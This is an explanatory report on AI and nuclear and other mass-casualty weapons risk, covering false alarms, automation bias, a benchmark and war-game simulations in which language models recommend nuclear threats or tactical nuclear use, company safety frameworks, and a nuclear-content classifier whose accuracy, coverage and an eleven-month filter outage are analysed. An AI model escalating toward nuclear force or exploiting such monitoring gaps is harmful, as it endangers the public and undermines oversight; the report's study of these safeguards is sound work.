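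Petrov told his superiors that the warning was a false alarm. He thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, he knew the satellite system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. He was right. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning, so nobody knows what would have happened if he had confirmed it.

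Today's AI might have prevented the alarm. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that could compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles, or detect a faulty sensor. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. But Agahi also points out that recognising a launch is different from judging whether it is a genuine threat, which takes political and military context. Petrov was making that judgement when he asked why anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He might have found the alarm harder to dismiss if the system could also have written a plausible answer to his question.

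Distrusting machines can also be fatal. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Researchers call this mistake algorithm aversion. The opposite mistake, relying too much on a machine, is automation bias.

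Kahn and colleagues tested both tendencies in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Participants identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were better than the public at judging when to trust the algorithm, perhaps because of their training, though the experiment could not establish the cause. This is mildly reassuring, but the cadets were volunteers taking a survey of about 12 minutes, and none of the decisions involved nuclear weapons. The result is therefore weak evidence of how an officer would behave during what looked like a real attack.

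Better systems may also make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more errors of automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A more accurate system can still be safer overall, even if its users are more likely to believe it when it is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that one system is wrong in 10 of every 1,000 assessments and its users catch half of those errors, leaving five uncaught. If a better system is wrong once in every 1,000 assessments, and its users catch 10% of its errors and miss the other 90%, an average of 0.9 errors remain uncaught.

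### Slovic and Lin on accurate information

Correct information can also lead to a terrible decision. Slovic and Lin (2026), writing for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that today's AI could raise the risk of war just by feeding biases that people already have, even if it never launches a weapon, recommends a strike or intends any harm.

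Paul Slovic is a psychologist known for his work on how people perceive risk. Herbert Lin, the Stanford researcher, thinks the alarm about AI and nuclear weapons is overdone, but here, as before, he worries about how people react to what AI tells them.

The main bias they discuss is psychic numbing, in which people's feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of victims. They describe a survey experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults considered a hypothetical ground war with Iran. The United States could win the war, but a nuclear strike on a city would end it sooner and without further American military deaths. Support for the strike was 31.6% among participants told it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6% among those told it would kill 2 million, 20 times as many.

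Participants later saw both strikes side by side. Support for the strike that would kill 2 million people fell to 5.1%, but the share who supported one strike or the other rose to 40%, and most of them chose the one that would kill 100,000. The comparison made people notice the difference in deaths, but it also made 100,000 deaths look moderate.

Another bias is to focus on whatever seems most urgent, such as saving troops, and neglect more distant consequences, such as ruined harvests and starvation. Slovic and Lin think AI would make both biases more dangerous because warnings, images and interpretations can now arrive faster than people can take them in. In their example, AI correctly detects that another country's mobile missile launchers are moving, but a worried official reads too much into the movement, a problem that more accurate AI would not solve.

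The experiment is good evidence that people respond weakly to very large death tolls, but it doesn't show that AI makes this worse, because it involved no AI and its participants were members of the public with no advisers to challenge them. Officials already had too much information in crises before chatbots existed. To measure AI's contribution, researchers would need to run the same crisis exercise with experienced officials, some with AI and some without.

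AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* predicts that AI will not start a nuclear war any time soon. Its position is closer to Slovic and Lin's than the titles suggest, since both expect a person to make the decision. They disagree mainly about how much AI would be to blame.

The survey also suggests that leaders' choices may depend on which options they see together. Staff who prepare those options could soon ask a language model for help, so the model's suggestions could affect what leaders choose.

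### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested eight models from American and Chinese developers on 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. Seventy-six scenarios concerned escalation in a crisis, and 25 each concerned arms control, whether to seek nuclear weapons, and how to respond to another country's nuclear programme.

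The researchers put different real countries in the decision-maker's role and added sentences that, for example, described the situation as a threat to the state's survival. This produced 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order, giving 380,560 responses.

In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, or threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force. Every model recommended using nuclear force in fewer than 2% of its responses, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Together, nuclear threats and use made up between 8% (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM) of a model's responses.

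The models were also inconsistent, as their answers to the escalation prompts show.

| Model | Gave the same answer all five times | Mixed nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
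| All models | 43% | 24% |

For about a quarter of the prompts, then, an official who asked five times would have received both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations, but a single answer would not have revealed this inconsistency. A consistent model is not necessarily a restrained one. Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its responses.

The country being advised affected the models' recommendations more than the added sentences did. Models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies. Of the responses for China that they examined closely, a quarter mentioned its no-first-use policy. The added sentences significantly raised the rate for only three models, by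 up to 8.3 percentage points.

A model's behaviour on one subject was a poor predictor of its behaviour on another. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the seven other models. When asked whether a country should seek nuclear weapons, every model answered no nearly every time.

#### From a text scenario to a real official

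These results describe what models choose from a list, and may not predict how AI advice would affect a real official's judgement. No officials took part, so the study could not measure whether anyone would follow the advice. The models had to choose immediately and could not ask for more intelligence, consult an ally or send a private message. In a small sample where the models could reject the list, they did so in 19% of escalation responses, usually to combine options or attach conditions.

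There was also no human comparison group. Experienced strategists given the same scenarios might threaten nuclear force as often as a model that does so 22% of the time. Without their answers, readers can rank the models by forcefulness but can't judge whether any of them is too forceful. A government's system would also have its own instructions and documents, and newer models have since replaced several of those tested.

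Small changes to a test can greatly change its results. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models led opposing states through simulated crises lasting many turns, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Longer games give models more chances to use these weapons, but length probably doesn't fully explain the result. If each side had an independent 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on every turn, only about 55% of 20-turn games would include nuclear use. The models may behave differently when they face an opponent that escalates too.

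The rules of the game may also have contributed. A LessWrong post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that the simulation's random accidents only made moves more aggressive. They also happened only after a crisis had reached the nuclear level. The accidents could have inflated the amount of nuclear use, but they do not explain how so many games reached that level.

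### Protections against insiders and mistakes

Nuclear organisations had to plan for dishonest, unwell and mistaken people long before AI. Under a two-person rule, nobody may handle a weapon or carry out another critical task alone. Each person must know enough about the task to notice if the other does something wrong, so an attacker would have to deceive or recruit both.

Requiring two people to agree helps less if both can be wrong for the same reason. Suppose each has a 10% chance of believing a false message. If they judge it independently, both will believe it 1% of the time. If whatever convinces one always convinces the other, both will believe it 10% of the time. Organisations therefore also want confirmation from a separate source, as when Petrov compared the satellite warning with ground radar. With AI, they need to check that two seemingly separate reports did not come from the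 same model or the same data.

Personnel reliability checks are meant to find people who might become willing to misuse their access, or unfit to have it. Employers examine a person's background, health, finances and behaviour before giving them access, and keep doing so afterwards. Colleagues must report worrying changes. An honest person who has received false information needs other help, such as time to think, a trusted way to confirm unexpected instructions, and superiors who do not punish false alarms.

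### Pledges of human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. The United States, Britain and France issued a joint statement in 2022 on the need to "maintain human control" of nuclear launches, according to War on the Rocks. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle in November 2024. A senior Trump administration official later told Politico that the administration also supports human control, Futurism reported.

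These pledges are easier to make than to carry out. *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025) quotes Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists, who knew of no standing Pentagon guidance on whether and how AI should be part of nuclear command and communications.

Governments may also be tempted to break the pledges. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes a survey experiment with British members of parliament and the public. In a hypothetical scenario, Russia invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on any NATO country that helped. Participants found the threat more credible and were more willing to back down when Russia had automated it. Even the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, kept a person involved. If it detected a nuclear attack and could not reach the leadership, it would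 pass the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer.

A government could keep its pledge and still make a decision based on a false AI assessment. In the case of the Chinese ship, people were in control throughout. Another article in War on the Rocks therefore proposes that states agree on a maximum acceptable probability of an accidental launch, much as regulators do for accidents at nuclear power plants. This would force governments to examine whole systems, including the people in them. But showing that a system met the standard would be very hard. If the annual risk had been constant, about 80 years without an accidental nuclear launch would not rule out a risk of almost 4% a year, which is far higher than anyone would accept. Governments would have to estimate the risk by testing parts of the system and studying near misses.

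### The call for fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological risks, proposes a more practical first step. Its *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) calls on every nuclear-armed state to carry out fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. These are regular, independent examinations of nuclear weapons and related systems, intended to make accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use as unlikely as possible.

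The organisation argues that AI undermines some assumptions behind earlier reviews, such as that engineers can fully test a technology and that it will then behave largely as designed. It also argues that having a "human in the loop" is not enough, because the person with the final say may rely on AI assessments or have too little time to keep up without them. Reviewers would therefore have to look beyond launch systems to the intelligence analysis and other information that shape a leader's view of a crisis. Such a review would cover the sort of mistake that nearly led American forces to board the Chinese ship.

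Congress ordered an independent American nuclear fail-safe review in 2022, and the reviewers finished it in 2024, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*. They finished before Los Alamos received OpenAI's model and the military began its current push to use AI widely, so their conclusions may already need updating. The Nuclear Threat Initiative has since held workshops on such reviews with experts and officials from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan.

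The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* points out that a state can review its own weapons without negotiating with anyone. This is a considerable advantage when arms control talks are going badly. However, other governments have to take the results largely on trust, because no state will publish the faults it finds in its nuclear forces.

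## How do AI companies test for and block help with weapons?

AI companies publish far more about the dangers of their products than nuclear-armed states publish about faults in their arsenals. Many large developers have a safety framework, a public document that names the abilities the company considers dangerous and explains how it will test for them and respond. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, proposed such frameworks in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have one. The main frameworks cover biological weapons in detail but contain much less about nuclear weapons or AI that manipulates people into helping with an attack.

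### What the frameworks cover

OpenAI announced changes to its voluntary framework in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how it complies with laws in California and the European Union. Anthropic also has a voluntary framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet legal requirements. Google DeepMind's main document is its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which it updated in April 2026.

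| Framework | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear and radiological weapons | Persuasion or manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, April 2025) | Tracked, with tests and safeguards | Research category | Handled elsewhere |
| Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI) | Three tiers of capability | Included, but the upper tiers focus on biological and chemical threats | Included, with an "exploratory" approach |
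| Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, July 2026) | Two thresholds | No threshold | No threshold |
| Frontier Compliance Framework (Anthropic) | Covered | Covered | Has a threshold |
| Frontier Safety Framework (Google DeepMind, April 2026) | Covered | Covered under the same heading | Has its own capability level |

Under its voluntary framework, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. In April 2025 it decided that nuclear and radiological weapons did not yet meet all of these criteria. One reason is probably that the danger is hard to measure, because OpenAI writes in its governance framework that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context". It also argues that fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to get. Both reasons are sound, but they mean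 that a model could become a much better nuclear adviser without clearly moving up a tier.

Anthropic's voluntary policy used to cover more types of weapons. AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, a summary of the October 2024 version, describes stronger safeguards for models that could help develop any chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop such weapons. The July 2026 version has weapon-specific thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons. Its threshold for automating research mentions "weapons development", but Anthropic currently tests that threshold only on AI research.

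The loss of the threshold for state programmes matters because the newcomers that AI helps most with nuclear weapons may be states with good engineers but no experience of building weapons. Anthropic's legal framework still covers nuclear threats, but the company's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 has a long section on chemical and biological tests and none on nuclear ones.

Companies have good reason to keep detailed results from tests of a model's nuclear knowledge secret, because reporting which technical questions it answered correctly would confirm the answers. They could still publish a government's overall judgement of whether the model had crossed an agreed threshold, since that would reveal little. Without such a judgement, outsiders cannot tell whether a model passed the tests or was never tested.

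### Manipulation of many people, or of one

Google DeepMind (2025) gave harmful manipulation its own capability level in September 2025, five months after OpenAI moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI handles persuasion through rules for its models, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. It argues that monitoring after release works better against manipulation than testing beforehand. The petition experiments partly support this, since the versions of a model that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. But monitoring starts only once people are talking to the model.

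Anthropic tests for manipulation by having a model run an influence campaign. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored high enough to reach the second tier of the company's threshold. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and its targets were simulated people.

Influence campaigns try to sway many people slightly. OpenAI's definition of harmful manipulation has a similar emphasis, with influence operations and election interference as its examples. A test of mass persuasion might miss a plotter who used AI to deceive one courier or win over one guard. OpenAI's separate category for loss of control includes an AI system acting on its own in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. That might cover an agent that hired people for a violent crime nobody had asked for, but not one following a human plotter's orders.

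### How a company tests a model

OpenAI uses some of its automated tests to rule out dangerous abilities, since a low score can be good evidence that a model is below a threshold. Because a high score does not prove that the model has crossed the threshold, the company also considers other evidence, such as expert red teaming. It treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.

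Anthropic does much of its weapons testing on a version of the model without the usual safeguards, because refusals could hide what the model can do. When testing Mythos 5.1, the company asked specialists to rate the help they received from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts could provide). Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. With so few experts and such large disagreements, the result depends heavily on whom the company asks.

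Anthropic also noticed that people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their later work. A nuclear version of this test would therefore need experts.

The companies also have to choose what to compare a model with. For its middle tier, OpenAI compares the help a novice gets with what the tools available in 2021 could provide. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons suggests comparing a model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date keeps a series of small increases from going unnoticed. If each of four successive models made success 1.5 times as likely as the one before, no single release would look dramatic, but together they would make success about five times as likely (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1).

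A past baseline, such as 2021, is less useful for deciding whether to block a particular model. If attackers can already get nearly the same help from a competitor's model, blocking this one will prevent less harm than the comparison with 2021 suggests. A company therefore needs the old baseline to measure how much AI has changed the danger, and a current one to measure what its own release adds.

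### The classifier that NNSA helped build

In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) to assess whether its models could help spread nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported on the tests that November, a month after President Biden called on the Department of Energy and other agencies to test AI in classified settings.

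NNSA staff spent a year red teaming Claude in a secure environment. The agency then prepared a list of risk indicators at a classification level that allowed sharing, and shared it with Anthropic. The indicators help distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic used them to build a classifier that labels conversations as concerning or benign, which it announced in August 2025.

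NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic wanted to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on artificial prompts. Anthropic generated hundreds of test cases from examples NNSA supplied, ran them through the classifier, and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right. Anthropic then made improvements and repeated the process.

This was a sensible way to cooperate without sharing secrets, but it may have made the classifier look better than it was. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reports that Anthropic used synthetic prompts both to train the classifier and to test it. Even if it kept the two sets separate, the test prompts would have resembled the training prompts more than real conversations do.

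### What 96% accuracy means

Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, wrongly flagged none of the benign ones and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. From these three figures it is possible to work out what the test contained. If *p* is the share of prompts that were concerning, the only errors were the 5.2% of them that the classifier missed, so

1 − 0.052*p* = 0.962

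and *p* is about 0.73. Nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were concerning, whereas almost all real conversations are benign.

This makes the headline figure a poor guide to how the classifier performs in use. A classifier that called every prompt concerning would have scored 73% on the test. One that called every prompt benign would have scored only 27%, but it would be right almost every time on real traffic, even though it would never flag a concerning prompt.

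The absence of false positives is also limited evidence, because the test seems to have included few benign prompts. According to CDO Magazine, it used 300 prompts in total. That figure must be rounded, because no whole number of errors out of 300 gives 96.2%, but it suggests that about 80 prompts were benign. A classifier that makes no mistakes on 80 benign prompts could still have an underlying false-positive rate of almost 4%.

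Suppose the true rate is 1% and 20 of every million conversations on nuclear subjects are concerning. Suppose also that a second stage of review removes 99% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the true ones. All these figures are invented except the 94.8% detection rate.

| | Concerning | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 20 | 999,980 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 19 | About 10,000 |
| Still flagged after a second review | 18 | About 100 |

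After the first stage, only about one alarm in 500 is real, and at five minutes each, a person would need more than 800 hours to check them all. After the second stage, about one alarm in seven is real and checking them takes about ten hours, but the system misses one more conversation that it should have flagged.

Something like this happened when Anthropic tried the classifier on real traffic. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier flagged harmless conversations about them. Anthropic's next stage of review, which looks at several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as discussions of current events. A question about a country's bomb programme may look odd by itself but ordinary alongside many others about the same news.

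A second review is less practical when the system has to block an answer immediately. In the invented example, a classifier that blocked everything it flagged would refuse about 10,000 innocent people to stop 19 worrying conversations. Companies that block in real time therefore need a very low false-positive rate or a way to exempt legitimate users, as Anthropic does for vetted life scientists.

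The nuclear classifier began as an experimental monitoring tool, and in August 2025 it covered only an unstated percentage of Claude traffic. The share of concerning conversations it could catch depended on its coverage as well as its accuracy. If it had monitored a random tenth of conversations, it would have caught at most about 9.5% of the concerning ones.

Anthropic says the classifier has caught concerning content in real use. In the example it gives, the company's own red teamers triggered the classifier with deliberately concerning prompts, without knowing it was running. This is good evidence that the system was working, but weaker evidence that it would recognise someone trying to look innocent.

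### Heidy Khlaaf's criticism

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and thinks the exercise may be pointless. In Matthew Gault's WIRED article *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* (2025), she called Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon both a magic trick and security theatre. According to the AI Now Institute's summary of her argument, a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

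Khlaaf is right that a successful classifier does not show there was anything dangerous to block. Anthropic published the classifier's test scores, but not what NNSA found about Claude's knowledge of nuclear weapons. If NNSA found that Claude had no useful knowledge, the classifier may so far have protected the public from very little.

But her argument assumes that the danger lies only in secrets. The specialists at the 2025 workshops worried that AI might combine scattered public information, which requires no secret training data. A model that reasons well might also work out things that were not in its training data. This is easier to believe now that AI systems are proving theorems whose proofs they were not trained on, although weapons work also depends on experiments and practical skill.

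Two months before the WIRED article, Anthropic justified the classifier partly by arguing that as models become more capable, developers need to watch whether those models can give users dangerous technical knowledge. If so, it makes sense to build the safeguard early, because the red teaming alone took a year.

The classifier could also be useful even if Claude knew no secrets, because it may detect someone who is trying to build a weapon. How much this helps depends on what the company does next, such as closing the account or alerting the authorities.

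NNSA could help settle the disagreement by saying whether Claude gave its testers anything useful. It might have to keep the details secret, but even a general answer would show whether the classifier protects against a present danger or a possible future one.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Only a few governments have the knowledge to test a model for nuclear risk, so a company in a dispute with its own government may be unable to get the tests done elsewhere. This became a practical problem in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of Claude, while Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use it to operate weapons without human involvement or for mass surveillance of Americans. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech over AI safety* (2026) reported that the Trump administration then ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's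 technology. In early March the Pentagon formally notified Anthropic that it had designated the company a supply chain risk, according to Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

Agencies had six months to phase out Anthropic's technology. An NNSA spokesperson said the Department of Energy was reviewing all its existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). In September, a senior Pentagon official said the Pentagon still considered the company a risk (Milwaukee Sun, *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*).

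It is not publicly clear whether NNSA's work with Anthropic continued after that review. The order was about using the company's technology, which would seem to include red teaming Claude inside a government system but might not include advising Anthropic about its classifier.

Anthropic could keep running the classifier without NNSA, because it has the software and the list of indicators. Updating it would be harder, because if a new model could help with weapons in ways the list doesn't cover, Anthropic would need someone with classified knowledge to recognise them.

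### Conversations that no filter checked

Safeguards can also fail because they are not running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes one such failure, which Anthropic disclosed in August. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. The system also did not record suspicious messages, so nobody could review them at the time.

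Anthropic later had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message that people had sent during those eleven months. Sonnet flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from other red teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clear misuse, though a handful could have had both harmful and harmless purposes.

These numbers give a rough idea of what a careful filter can achieve. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Sonnet would have flagged about 1.3 million exchanges, so its actual rate must have been far lower. But a filter can also raise few alarms because it misses harmful exchanges, and no one could tell from the flagged transcripts how many Sonnet had missed.

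Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, but said that finding it made it seem more likely that other unknown gaps existed. That conclusion is fair and probably applies to other developers too. Outsiders can learn from a published framework which safeguards a company intends to run, but they usually have to trust the company to notice when one is off.

### Models that nobody monitors

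Anthropic could search the contractors' past conversations because they took place on systems it controlled. A developer cannot do this when people run an open-weight model on their own computers. It could supply a classifier with the model, but users would not have to run the classifier.

A cloud company that runs an open-weight model for customers can still monitor their messages, because the messages pass through its computers. It could use the same kind of filter as Anthropic, which planned to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic also says some companies have adopted classifiers for biological weapons similar to its own. These measures would not apply to copies of a model that people run privately.

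For those copies, the developer has to take most of its precautions before release. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, and test the model with its safeguards removed before deciding whether to publish the weights. But it may not have a government partner that can test for nuclear risks.

Open-weight models also limit what safeguards on closed models can achieve. A person whom Claude or ChatGPT refuses to help can try an open-weight model instead. If the best open-weight models matched closed models a year later, the safeguards would delay that person by up to a year. The delay could still be useful if governments used it to improve security or prepare for an attack. The safeguards would also stop people who did not look elsewhere, or who revealed themselves by asking a monitored model first.

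The frameworks take into account competitors that take fewer precautions. If another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's 2026 policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place, but did not lower its existing safeguards.

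The case for such flexibility is that a careful company may achieve little by stopping alone while less careful ones continue. But the flexibility also gives every developer a reason to relax its safeguards when one competitor does. The argument is weakest for a model that is well ahead of the others, because its developer's safeguards may be the main thing keeping its most dangerous abilities from the public until other models catch up.

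## What do laws and treaties require?

A company can't rewrite the law as it can its own safety framework. The law on weapons of mass destruction is mostly decades old and deals with governments, materials and people's intentions. A few newer laws regulate AI developers directly, mainly by requiring them to publish and follow safety plans.

### The weapons treaties

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. They promise not to help states without nuclear weapons get them. The other members promise not to build such weapons or to "seek or receive any assistance" in making them, and they accept IAEA inspections. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

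The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty binds governments, so an AI company can't break it. A government without nuclear weapons probably would break it by asking a chatbot for help with a bomb, since the treaty covers any assistance. But inspectors mainly track nuclear material and don't read a government's chatbot conversations, so they could easily miss the breach.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allow microbes and toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes but not as weapons. A model's answer could count as help in making these weapons, even though it is neither a microbe nor a chemical. The biological convention forbids members to help any state or international organisation make them, while the chemical convention forbids members to help "anyone", which includes terrorists.

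The chemical and biological weapons conventions are also promises by governments. Both require member states to take domestic measures that cover private people, and the chemical convention specifically requires criminal laws. The chemical convention also has its own inspectors, while the biological convention has none, although most of the concern about AI centres on biology.

National criminal laws usually depend on what someone knew or intended. In the United States, for example, a 1999 law makes it a crime to pass on information about making a weapon of mass destruction, but only if the person sharing it intends it to be used in a violent federal crime or knows that the recipient intends to use it that way. A company that doesn't know about a conversation with its AI model would not normally meet either test, and the law treats the model itself as software.

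### Resolution 1540 and non-state actors

The treaties were written mainly for governments. In April 2004, less than three months after A.Q. Khan confessed on television to selling nuclear technology, the UN Security Council tried to address non-state actors as well. Its Resolution 1540 legally bars every UN member from supporting non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Members must also outlaw such efforts, including helping or financing them, and control the relevant materials and exports.

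The resolution defines a non-state actor as any person or entity acting without a state's lawful authority, so it covers lone attackers as well as groups. It also requires governments to control "technology", which can include information, on existing control lists. But each government writes its own laws, and the UN committee that reviews progress cannot punish anyone. The resolution therefore restricts help from an AI model only to the extent that national law does.

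Governments have been slow to add AI to these agreements. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. Herzog and colleagues report that specific language on AI-related nuclear risks disappeared from the final draft document of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 2026 review conference. That language would have given governments an agreed starting point, though not a legal duty. Herzog and colleagues want a standing forum where AI developers and security experts decide together which new AI abilities need limits.

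### Export controls and nuclear secrets

Export controls apply to information as well as equipment. Groups of supplier states agree on lists of sensitive items, and each member enforces them through its own law. Under American rules, sending unpublished know-how for making a controlled item to someone abroad can require a licence, even by email. A chatbot's answer containing such know-how could in principle also count as an export.

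These rules generally exempt published information, so a model that repeats a textbook would not break them. The law is less clear when a model works out something nobody has published. The company behind the model might not know the answer exists, but American export law allows civil penalties without proof of intent, so ignorance might not protect it. No well-known case has tested this.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule, which would not have restricted open-weight models.

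American secrecy law goes further than export law in one respect. The Atomic Energy Act treats all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons as Restricted Data unless the government has declassified it. The Act makes no exception for ideas that someone works out alone, so lawyers call such information "born secret". Read literally, it would cover a nuclear weapon design that an AI model derived from ordinary physics.

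That does not make the company a criminal, because the main offences for disclosing such data require intent to harm the United States or help another country, or at least reason to believe the data will be used that way. It is also unclear whether the government can constitutionally classify privately developed ideas. In 1979 it persuaded a judge to block a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on the question.

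The law may affect developers who test models more than people who use chatbots. A company that tried to get nuclear secrets out of its model and confirmed which answers were right could create information the Act protects. This is another reason for developers to work with NNSA.

### California's law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first law of its kind in the country. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024.

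The Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Its definition of catastrophic risk, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, has two parts. First, a model must be at foreseeable risk of contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Second, the incident must involve the model doing one of these things:

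- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes information that is publicly available "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. This fits the idea of uplift, but the Act does not settle whether a model's combination of facts counts as publicly available if the facts are public only separately.

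A large developer must publish a framework for managing these risks, follow it and review it every year. By the time it releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part. It can remove details to protect public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. These disclosures could help outsiders learn whether a company tested a model for nuclear risks at all.

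The Act does not specify which safeguards a company must use or how much risk is acceptable, so a company that writes a cautious framework takes on stricter legal duties than one that writes a vague framework. It does forbid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it protects employees who report serious dangers.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger. Most of the incidents covered by the definition involve actual harm. If someone spent months using a model to work on a weapon, the developer would not have to report it unless harm followed or the case met another part of the definition. The months when Anthropic's biological-weapon filters did not run on contractors' platforms would not in themselves count as a critical safety incident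 either. Whether such a gap broke the law would depend on what the company had promised in its framework.

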